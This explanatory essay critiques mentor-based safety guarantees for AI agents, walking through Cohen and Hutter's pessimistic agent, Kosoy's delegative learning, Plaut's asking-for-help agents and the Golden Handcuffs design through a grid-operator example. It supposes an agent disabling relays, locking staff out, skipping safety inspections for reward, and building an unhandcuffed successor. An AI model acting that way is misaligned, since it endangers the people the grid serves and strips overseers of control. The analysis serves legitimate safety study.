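# Why "no worse than the human mentor" is a weak safety standard for advanced AI

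## What does it mean to require that an AI do no worse than its human mentor?

An AI agent chooses a series of actions over time instead of only answering questions. Some of those actions can do irreversible harm, and an agent that learns by trial and error may discover this too late. One line of research in AI safety therefore lets the agent hand decisions that look unfamiliar or risky to a trusted person, called the mentor (or "advisor" or "expert" in some papers). A series of theorems shows that an agent built this way ends up roughly as capable, or roughly as safe, as its mentor. The mentor standard is the requirement that the agent do no worse than its mentor. Similar standards appear in the argument that AI systems trained to imitate people are safe, and in the law on automated vehicles, which uses a good human driver as its measure.

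"No worse than the mentor" can mean at least three different requirements, and a system can satisfy one of them while badly failing another.

### A newcomer in the control room

A new operator in the control room of a regional electricity grid handles switching, which means opening and closing breakers, taking lines out of service for repair, and rerouting power when something fails. Most of her mistakes cost a little money and she can fix them within the hour, but a few are irreversible. If she makes a line live while a crew is still working on it, someone may die. If she takes out the wrong line on a cold evening, its load can shift to neighbouring lines, trip them in turn, and black out a whole region. Mistakes like these, which cause large and permanent harm, are severe errors.

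Whenever she is unsure, she can call a senior colleague down the corridor who has thirty years' experience on the desk, and he decides that step for her.

If an AI agent takes her place, the senior operator is its mentor, and calling him is deferring. When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the action at that step, and the agent carries on from there. The agent and the mentor each have a policy, a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, based on everything seen so far.

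An agent needs to be able to ask its mentor for help because it cannot always learn safely from experience alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can only tell them apart by trying one. Likewise, even a clever operator facing two unlabelled switches in a control room would need to ask someone who knows what they do.

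The mentor need not be brilliant. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows the mentor to be a human or some known-safe program, and Plaut and colleagues allow one whose choices fall short of the best. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a design in which the mentor only has to know a safe action, and need not recognise every catastrophic one. That requirement is easier to meet. The senior operator can take a line out safely himself, but he might well miss the one fatal step in a forty-step switching plan that somebody else wrote.

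In all these designs, the agent also calls on its mentor less often over time. Over a long run it takes nearly all the actions itself, so the standard has to hold for what it does without consulting the mentor.

### Three readings of "no worse"

On the equal-results reading, the company compares what the agent's decisions bring in over a long run, minus the losses from its mistakes, with the same total for the senior operator. Researchers call the agent's shortfall regret. The agent can pass even if its regret keeps growing, provided regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average shortfall per step goes to zero. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret that grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of steps. Leaving constants aside, that means a regret of 100 after a thousand steps and 10,000 after a million, while the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

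The strictness of this standard depends on where the comparison starts. Cohen and Hutter compare agent and mentor from whatever position the agent has reached. An agent that has already blacked out the region can therefore look perfectly good, because the senior operator could do no better after the blackout. (Cohen and Hutter prove their safety claim separately, without relying on this comparison.) Plaut and colleagues object to this method and instead start the agent and mentor in the same state, then let each act separately, so the blackout counts against the agent.

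The company could instead ignore totals and consider only which actions the senior operator would ever be willing to take. On the no-new-actions reading, the agent must never take an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent, one that judges each plan by the worst outcome it still counts as plausible, very probably meets this condition, given some limits on how hard the forbidden actions are to compute. They named the result "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", which has since become the name of a design principle. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that someone using this principle needs to trust the mentor only to avoid the particular bad outcomes in question. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially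 Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), reasoning that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor copy of a human.

The company could instead compare error rates, meaning the chance of a severe error per decision. If the senior operator makes one severe error in every 100,000 switching decisions (an invented figure), the equal-rate reading allows the agent the same rate. Road law comes closest to this. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but the government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes that standard as a set of driving behaviours and gives no number.

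### How a system meets one reading and fails another

Suppose the senior operator makes 2,000 switching decisions a year and a severe error costs £50 million. If he makes an expected 0.02 severe errors a year, his expected annual loss is £1 million. An agent that errs three times as often has an expected loss of £3 million, but suppose it also finds cheaper routes for the power and saves £1,500 per decision, or £3 million a year. The agent then finishes £1 million ahead of its mentor, with no regret, while the region faces three times the risk of a blackout. Any reading of "no worse" that adds everything into one total permits this trade, and whether the trade is acceptable depends on whether the price put on a blackout was right.

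The no-new-actions reading fails in a different way. Suppose the senior operator's error rate comes entirely from one bad habit. When the desk is busy, about once in a hundred decisions, he skips the confirming call to the crew on the line, and one skipped call in a thousand ends in a severe error, which gives his overall rate of one in 100,000. An agent that skips the call every time to save time and money does only what he sometimes does, but its error rate is one in 1,000, a hundred times his.

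This kind of drift also appears in the mathematics. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, in a world where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives one half. They had wondered whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, but at every level of pessimism the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. As they remark, this is an improvement when the coin is harmless. But the proof depends only on which choice has the higher reward, so an agent could also drift toward skipping a phone call if that has the higher reward.

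An agent can also fail the no-new-actions test by being safer than its mentor. If it finds a switching order that no operator has used and that halves the severe errors, it beats the senior operator on error rate but breaks the rule. Ebtekar and Cohen list this among the limits of their design, which treats good and bad novelty alike and so rules out some benign actions. An agent that refuses every request to touch a line would have a very low error rate but fail the equal-results test, because the repairs would never get done.

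A claim that a system is "as safe as a human expert" isn't very informative unless it specifies which meaning is intended. Proofs mostly establish "equal results" and "no new actions", but most people probably take the claim to mean "equal rate".

### The arithmetic of a small error rate

All three readings leave out how many decisions the agent takes. Exposure is the number of decisions over which an error rate applies. Write *p* for the error rate and *n* for the exposure. Two formulas do most of the work from here on:

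$$\text{expected severe errors} = p \times n$$

$$\text{chance of at least one severe error} = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For the second formula, the chance of getting through a single decision without a severe error is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* decisions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one severe error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds its model on a more general form of the same product, in which the chance may differ from step to step. It defines each step's chance on the condition that no catastrophe has happened yet, so the steps do not have to be independent.

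Suppose the senior operator's rate is still one in 100,000 and the agent's is the same. The agent makes 20,000 decisions a year, compared with his 2,000, because it also handles small adjustments that nobody used to bother with.

| Exposure | Decisions | Expected severe errors | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior operator, one year | 2,000 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Agent, one year | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
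| Senior operator, thirty years | 60,000 | 0.6 | 45.1% |
| Agent, five years | 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |

The agent accumulates a human operator's whole career of exposure in three years. Under the equal-rate reading, it has done no worse than the operator. The table also shows why a clean record is weak evidence of safety, since at this rate more than half of all operators would retire without a single severe error. The two right-hand columns nearly agree when the numbers are small, but they diverge as the expected count approaches one, where there is still a better than one-in-three chance that no severe error occurs.

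A guarantee of doing no worse than the mentor can become meaningless over enough decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe, minus the agent's chance. They want this total regret to approach zero as the run gets longer, and they are right to be strict, because a tiny average regret per decision is compatible with one ruinous mistake. But if the senior operator errs at a constant rate of one in 100,000, he has only about one chance in 22,000 of getting through a million decisions without an error. The agent's chance can't be lower than his by more than that, so its regret would be close to zero even if it were certain to cause a blackout, and the company would learn nothing from the guarantee. Under the same assumptions, the paper also proves the bound for the sum of the per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe,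 which means the agent's expected number of severe errors can exceed the mentor's only by a vanishing amount. That is about as good as a mentor standard gets, but it still allows the agent to make severe errors at the mentor's full rate across all the decisions it makes.

### What the standard already rules out

The mentor standard is still useful. Designers usually train an agent by giving it a score to maximise and letting it search for actions that raise the score, and they cannot list in advance every harmful way of doing that. A grid agent scored on efficiency might disable the protective relays because they sometimes interrupt supply unnecessarily. It might cut off a village that is expensive to serve, or lock staff out of the system because they sometimes lower its score. The senior operator would never do these things, and under the no-new-actions reading that is enough to rule them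 out, even if nobody had thought of them.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if people can trust the mentor not to cause a particular catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it either, even if nobody knows how to describe that catastrophe or would recognise it immediately. Few other AI safety proposals have a proven guarantee like this, although the proof concerns an idealised agent that nobody could run at any useful scale.

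The mentor standard rules out a great deal, but it may not rule out enough. Much depends on whether the condition in Cohen and Hutter's result holds. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their own guarantee assumes mentors who never cause the bad event, and that how feasible this is still needs study.

There are several objections to this standard. Once a mentor has made a severe error, proofs that rule out unprecedented events may no longer rule out that error. People make more mistakes when a situation is new, fast and high-stakes, which is when an agent is most likely to ask its mentor for help. A spotless record covers only the situations the mentor has met. Even a very low human error rate leads to regular disasters once an agent makes millions of decisions, and thousands of copies of one agent can all make the same mistake on the same day. Some of the senior operator's safety came from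 second signatures, waiting periods and colleagues who could stop him. He also had a job, a reputation and neighbours on the same grid to lose, and an AI that copies his decisions has none of these. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that learning from human behaviour, which includes malice and the pursuit of power, becomes especially worrying when the learner can act at a scale and speed that the humans it learns from never could.

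## Which guarantees tie an agent's safety to its mentor's?

The case for giving an agent a mentor starts from a problem with agents that learn alone. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does as well as possible from whatever situation it is in, in every world whose rules a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent has to try everything and keep trying it.

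Suppose the grid agent shuts down a substation in some unusual way five times, gets poor results, and never tries it again. In some possible world consistent with everything the agent has seen, a sixth shutdown would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule this world out without a sixth attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in every such world, so it has to try again, and the same argument then applies to a seventh attempt.

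Trying everything is fatal in a dangerous world. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The general theorem is that any event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the second outcome is little better, because an agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too. The proof assumes that nothing in the real world brings near-maximal reward forever, but every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time tries everything even without that assumption.

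One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he never knew for sure, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent in a dangerous world must therefore either accept less than the best policy or learn from something other than its own trials. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, its results at least match the mentor's. They say that people need to trust the mentor not to cause whatever disaster they fear from reckless exploration, since otherwise there would be no point in having the mentor explore instead.

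### How the pessimistic agent chooses

When the mentor isn't acting, Mentee maximizes expected reward, so nothing in its design keeps it from pursuing a harmful plan that it expects to yield high reward. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a restraint against such plans.

The agent starts with a list, possibly infinite, of world-models. A world-model is a complete guess about how the world responds to actions, and gives a probability for each observation and reward that might come next. The agent gives every model a starting weight and then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the models that predicted best.

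At each step the agent ranks its models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight passes a fixed share, β. It scores every plan by the lowest reward it would expect under any model in that set, and picks the plan with the best score. Here is an invented example with four models and two plans:

| World-model | Weight | Reward from rerouting over an old line | Reward from the usual route |
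| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises expected reward picks the old line, which has an expected reward of 0.86, against 0.69 for the usual route. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 considers only models A, B and C, whose weights add up to 0.97. It also picks the old line, because the lowest reward any of those models predicts for it is 0.8. With β = 0.99, the agent also considers model D, which lowers the old line's worst case to zero, so it takes the usual route.

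The agent also keeps a weighted list of guesses about the mentor's policy. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the score that mentor would get in that world. It defers if the mentor's score is higher than its own best worst-case score plus a random positive number. If its own score is 0.6, the mentor's score is 0.8 and the random number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers one time in ten. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case score of zero.

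Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually matches its mentor and almost stops deferring to it, but they don't bound how long either takes.

### Theorem 11 and the imaginary world behind it

Their main safety result is Theorem 11, which they call the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. Take any event *E* that has never happened, such as a region-wide blackout. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never take the action that makes *E* happen for the first time, over its whole lifetime:

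$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)}$$

Here μ is the true world-model, *w*(μ) is the weight the agent gave it at the start, and *c<sub>E</sub>* is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a hypothetical twin of the real world that is identical until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever after. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds before *E*, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction, *c<sub>E</sub>*, of the true model's weight. While the twin is in the agent's top set, any plan that causes *E* at the next step has a worst-case score of zero. The agent therefore chooses a plan that scores above zero, or defers if there is none.

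Misleading evidence could still lower the twin's weight enough to drop it from the top set. Cohen and Hutter limit the chance of this with a standard result about fair bets. The true model's weight has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, one in a hundred of ever falling to a hundredth, and so on. The twin can drop out only if its weight falls from *c<sub>E</sub>* · *w*(μ) to 1 − β, which gives the fraction in the formula.

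The pessimism the theorem demands depends on *c<sub>E</sub>* · *w*(μ), the twin's starting weight. Suppose that weight is one in a million. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. To get the chance of failure down to 1%, 1 − β has to be one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor run things for a while first, so that the agent begins with much more weight on the truth. This helps up to a point, but if the agent starts out thinking the twin a million times less likely than the truth, that ratio won't change until *E* happens, however long the apprenticeship. An agent this pessimistic would probably rely on its mentor for a very long time.

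The theorem also requires the twin to be on the agent's list, which means some program must be able to check for *E* within the computing limits on the agent's world-models, though nobody has to write that program. Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same probability, an unprecedented event has no value to the agent as a means to anything else, because the agent's worst-case score is zero from that point on.

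### When the mentor makes the choice

Theorem 11 allows *E* to happen if the mentor picks the action. On a cold evening, when every plan scores zero, the agent hands control to the senior operator. If he takes the wrong line out of service and blacks out the region, the theorem still holds, because the agent didn't choose that action. People can conclude that a blackout will probably never happen only if they trust him never to cause one.

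The exemption covers fewer steps as the agent defers less. Suppose the mentor commits the fatal act once in 10,000 decisions, and the agent defers 500 times in its life (both figures are invented). The mentor then has about a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, however many steps the agent takes on its own. A pessimistic agent can therefore be much safer than a mentor who works alone, at least until *E* first happens, since the theorem doesn't cover repeats. The 5% is probably too low, though, because it assumes the mentor is as reliable on these 500 steps as on any others. They include the steps where the agent found no safe option, and people may well do worse on those.

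### An advisor who never falls into a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee that depends much more heavily on the human. She defines a trap as a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. She argues that people already know how to avoid the traps in any task they can do, but that much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so it makes sense to keep a person involved. She calls the mentor the "advisor" and deferring "delegation".

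Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, has at least a small fixed probability of taking one of the best long-term actions.

The agent holds a finite list of hypotheses, each covering both how the world works and what the advisor would do. At regular intervals it draws one at random, with probability proportional to its current belief in each, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action it checks that the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If he never would under even one of them, the agent delegates to him. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, since otherwise it could never take a calculated risk.

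This agent can do better than its advisor, because it learns from him which actions are safe and then finds the best of them itself. Its results approach those of the best possible policy as it plans further ahead. Leaving aside constants, which can be large, the bound on its regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the planning horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The number of delegations rises only from about 10 to about 100.

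The agent can also repeat the advisor's mistakes. It treats any action the advisor might take as safe, so the proof holds only if the advisor has exactly zero probability of entering a trap. If the advisor would skip a safety check once in 10,000 decisions, the agent counts skipping it as safe and may do so whenever it expects a higher reward.

An earlier post of Kosoy's, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also covers corrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward signal stop being reliable, perhaps because someone has misled the operator or tampered with his instruments. The advisor must avoid leading the agent into these states too. Kosoy admits in the post that this requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It also rules out the use that interests her most, an AI that prevents catastrophes, because it assumes the advisor can already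 avoid every catastrophe himself.

In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists, since telling catastrophic actions from good ones would require him to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem. She replied that it might be reasonable to expect an advisor to act sanely when left to himself, but not when he works with the AI. Even if the agent behaved exactly like him, he wouldn't know the reasoning behind its last hundred actions, so he couldn't just take over. She proposed that the advisor keep a diary of his reasoning as he goes, so that the agent, which imitates him, learns to keep one too.

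The reader then described an AI halfway through building a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who doesn't know how reactors work. Kosoy answered that the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the agent wouldn't either. This seems right, but the guarantee then depends on whether the advisor can tell a sound explanation from a convincing but unsound one.

Kosoy has since generalised the setup to allow the advisor a small chance of losing long-term value or entering a corrupt state. She has also suggested judging the advisor by his beliefs about the world instead of by the facts. The agent would then do as well as possible given the advisor's beliefs. This guarantee is weaker, but building the agent would still be the advisor's best option as far as he could tell.

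### Survival as a product

Plaut and colleagues have their agent judge situations by their resemblance to earlier ones rather than use weighted lists of world-models, which are hard to compute with. As in their 2024 model, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from what the mentor does when asked for help.

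At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. Among past cases in which the agent asked for help and the mentor chose that action, the agent finds the one most like the present case. If the two are similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.

The key assumption, local generalization, is that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn, in a standard technical sense. Conditions like these are hard to avoid, because Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that in general an agent either keeps asking for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would.

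Under these conditions, Theorem 6 of the 2025 paper shows that as the run gets longer, the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. They fall more slowly the more dimensions it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps allow about 32,000 requests for help and a regret of 0.03 with one dimension, and about 530,000 requests and a regret of 0.53 with ten. The bounds for ten dimensions guarantee very little, and a real control room would need far more than ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that starting the agent off with existing data could help a lot.

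The algorithm also has to measure resemblance perfectly, and early experiments suggest that this will be difficult. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent call on a mentor and compared several ways of deciding when it should ask. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, and it worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun.

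Suppose, though, that all the conditions hold and the agent's regret is exactly zero. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The agent's chance is the same, so a catastrophe is more likely than not even though the agent has met its guarantee. For a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over those steps, the mentor's risk per step would have to be about 1 in a million. More training doesn't fix this, because training only brings the agent closer to its mentor.

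The 2025 paper does keep the guarantee meaningful when the mentor is almost sure to fail. Plaut and colleagues now compare the logarithms of the two chances of survival instead of subtracting one chance from the other, so regret measures their ratio. An agent with a hundredth of its mentor's chance has a large regret, even if both chances are tiny. The bound requires every action to leave at least some fixed chance of survival. But it's still a comparison with the mentor, so an agent that matches his 37% chance of survival still has zero regret.

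### Asking less of the mentor

Some recent work tries to rely less on a single mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent has several mentors, and its results eventually match those of the best one, but the most careless mentor can still cause an unprecedented event.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut and Liaw (2025) removed the mentor altogether. Their agent has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. At each step it either follows that policy, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains and earns zero. It learns nothing when it abstains, so it must experiment, but only on inputs close enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't lose too much. The longer it will run, the further from familiar inputs it can experiment. Its average shortfall against the best possible policy goes to zero, provided that rewards change gradually as inputs become less familiar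 and that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Plaut and Liaw also prove that no safe way to learn exists if every input is far from familiar ones.

There is some evidence that the option to stop helps in practice. In a 2025 experiment summarised by Plaut, Bonagiri and colleagues told agents built on 12 language models that they could quit a risky task, and tested them on 144 simulated tasks. With detailed instructions on when to quit, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model did the scoring, and no comparison group received only a general reminder to be safe, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from quitting.

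Abstaining is safe only if doing nothing is safe. For a chatbot it usually is, but a grid operator who does nothing about an overloaded line may cause a blackout. In jobs like this, someone has to act, and the guarantees below mostly depend on how well that person does the job.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it assumes of the mentor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | In the long run, at least as much reward as the mentor gets | Can be far from the best, but people must trust the mentor not to cause a disaster while exploring |
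| Theorem 11 (Cohen and Hutter) | The agent probably never causes a given event for the first time | Nothing for the theorem itself; to rule the event out, the mentor must never cause it |
| Delegation (Kosoy) | Results close to the best possible policy, with few delegations | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes a best action |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | A chance of avoiding catastrophe close to the mentor's, with ever rarer requests for help | May make errors, but follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable family, and its choices carry over to similar situations |
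| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Results that match the best of several mentors, and no simple unprecedented event unless a mentor causes it first | To rule the event out, none of the mentors may ever cause it |
| Abstaining (Plaut) | An average shortfall against the best policy that goes to zero | No mentor, but a fallback that is always safe |

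## If the mentor has made a mistake once, how often may the agent make it?

Anyone who has worked at a control desk for thirty years has made mistakes. A guarantee that the agent won't do anything its mentor would never do gives little protection against the mistakes the mentor has already made.

Cohen and Hutter prove their "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" result (Corollary 12) by considering the event *E* that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability zero. The mentor can't cause *E*, by definition, and by Theorem 11 a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it, so *E* probably never happens. This argument only works if the mentor's probability of taking the action is exactly zero. The corollary treats an action the mentor takes once in a billion decisions the same as one he takes every day, and it doesn't limit how often the agent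 takes either.

There may be very few actions that a human has exactly zero probability of taking. The senior operator would never knowingly cut off a hospital, but he could do it by mistyping a breaker number. Theorem 11 gives better protection against events that are possible but have never happened, because it doesn't require the mentor's probability of causing them to be zero.

### An agent that prefers heads

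Theorem 15 covers the coin-flipping mentor, whose agent comes to favour heads however pessimistic it is, because heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only one half. The mentor averages three quarters per step, and the agent eventually does at least that well from any point in its run. But the agent discounts the future, so a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. If it picked tails and then alternated between heads and tails, the smaller reward would always come first, and its discounted average would fall just short of three quarters (0.737 if each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before). The agent therefore has to pick heads more than half the time. At that discount the proof guarantees only about 51% heads, though the agent could pick heads every time.

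Cohen and Hutter imagine an outside observer who wonders whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor makes every choice, there is only a small chance that the observer ever becomes 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. If the agent makes the choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. So an agent can make an unlikely event certain even if it never does anything its mentor wouldn't do.

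Theorem 11 still applies here. If the agent is very pessimistic, the mentor will probably make the choice that finally convinces the observer, with an ordinary toss of heads on one of the rare occasions when the agent defers to him.

Theorem 15 concerns one invented world and doesn't prove that agents drift towards harmful habits in general, but a mentor's rare shortcut could become more frequent in the same way if it saves money. Suppose that when a storm trips a power line, operators must wait for a crew to inspect it before switching it back on. The senior operator skips the inspection about once in 500 faults, when he feels sure that a branch brushed the line and fell clear. Each skipped inspection saves £2,000, but one in 1,000 starts a fire that costs the company £500,000, an average of £500 per skipped inspection. Skipping therefore saves money on average, so an agent that maximises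 the company's reward would skip every inspection and start about 500 times as many fires as the mentor.

Pessimism would probably hold the agent back at first, because some plausible world-model would predict much worse losses. More learning removes this hesitation, because the shortcut does improve results by the company's measure.

### The second time is also a first time

The agent keeps some restraint even after the mentor has made a mistake once. If *E* has happened exactly once, then "*E* happens for the second time" is an unprecedented event, and Theorem 11 can apply to it too. A program that checks for *E* can usually also count how often it happens, so the agent's list will include a model that matches the real world except that rewards stop at the second occurrence. If the mentor has blacked out the region once, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause a second blackout.

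The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth occurrences, but each needs its own twin, and the protection gets weaker. The weights of all the world-models add up to one, so the twins for higher counts must eventually have almost no weight. With β = 0.99, a twin is guaranteed to be among the models the agent considers only if its weight exceeds 1%, and fewer than 100 models can exceed that at once. Beyond some number of occurrences, no twin has enough weight, and the agent can treat the mistake as a normal part of its task.

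### Counting occurrences with Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published the Golden Handcuffs agent and worked out how its protection weakens with each occurrence. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is a large number that the designers choose. Unlike the pessimistic agent, which looks for a worst case, it maximises ordinary expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on environments that have shorter programs. Once it is used to good rewards, it believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot.

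Before each step, the agent calculates the best value it can expect, on a scale where the maximum reward forever is worth 1. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. Suppose *L* is 999 and the agent estimates a 1 in 500 chance that it is about to receive −999 forever. Even if it would otherwise receive the maximum reward forever, its expected value is −1, so it hands over to a mentor. The agent also hands over at random times, less and less often, to learn from its mentors' strategies.

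How readily the agent hands over when something new happens depends on how simple the event is to describe. *K*(*E*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can read the history so far and decide whether *E* has just happened. The agent's prior includes environments in which the terrible reward starts at the first occurrence of *E*, and others in which it starts at the second or the tenth. The shorter the program for *E*, the more weight these environments get. Corollary 6 of the paper shows that the agent can choose an action that makes *E* happen for the *n*th time only if

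$$n \log^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

where the logarithm is binary and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *E*, *L* or *n*. If the right-hand side is 1,000, *n* has to be at least 37, so only a mentor can cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

| Right-hand side | Occurrences that only a mentor can cause | First occurrence the agent can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2nd |
| 10 | 2 | 3rd |
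| 100 | 9 | 10th |
| 1,000 | 36 | 37th |
| 10,000 | 178 | 179th |

This protection is strong against severe errors. A mentor who causes a blackout once in 100,000 decisions would need about 3.6 million decisions to cause 36, or sixty careers like the senior operator's. The protection is much weaker against bad habits. If the senior operator skips one inspection in 500, he will have skipped 36 after about 18,000 faults, and from then on the bound allows the agent to skip every inspection.

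The bound also weakens quickly as the event gets more complicated. Each extra bit in the description of *E* halves the right-hand side, so ten extra bits reduce 1,000 to just under 1, and then the agent may be the first to cause *E*. Ebtekar and Cohen don't give a value for *C*, so a designer couldn't calculate how large *L* needs to be for a real control room.

On the other hand, the same mistake can be described in many ways. "The first skipped inspection during a flood" is a new event even if the senior operator has skipped hundreds in dry weather, and the agent may still hesitate if the description is short enough. But in the proof, the probabilities that measure how novel each moment is add up to less than one over the agent's lifetime, so for any given *L* only a finite number of moments can be novel enough to force a handover.

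Unlike Theorem 11, Corollary 6 does not allow even a small probability of failure. Ebtekar and Cohen point out another benefit, which is that when a simple catastrophic event happens for the first time, the agent immediately yields to a mentor, who can repair the damage or shut the agent down. They also list several problems, including that nobody can compute the ideal agent exactly and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

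### Copying how often the mentor does things

Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), develops another guarantee alongside the one about novel events. If an event has a limited probability when the mentor acts, it also has a limited probability when an imitator acts in the mentor's place. This guarantee covers how often an event happens as well as whether it can happen.

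*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that receives no reward, so it has no incentive to take shortcuts that would increase one. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about the mentor's policy and considers only the highest-weighted ones. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these guesses assigns. When the guesses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator defers to the mentor with the remaining probability, θ.

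If the mentor's true policy is among the leading guesses, the imitator never picks an action on its own more often than the mentor would. Deferring adds at most θ times the mentor's own probability, so at each step:

$$\Pr[\text{imitator's system takes } a] \le (1+\theta) \Pr[\text{mentor takes } a]$$

When θ is 5%, an inspection that the mentor skips once in 500 times is skipped at most 1.05 times in 500, and the coin comes up heads at most 52.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also prove that θ shrinks over time, because the expected sum of its cubes over the imitator's lifetime is finite.

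They illustrate this with a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client wants a particular mix, such as a Michelin star every time but vegetarian options on only a third of nights, and leaves if the recommendations become clearly inconsistent with it. The imitator starts with about half a million possible versions of the employee it is copying. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. After 1,000 steps in one run, the employee would have chosen a certain combination of restaurant features for one client 22% of the time. The imitator gave that combination a probability of only 11%, and the probability it left unassigned went to asking her for help. An agent that merely avoided recommendations she would never make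 could have sent the same client to the same kind of restaurant every night.

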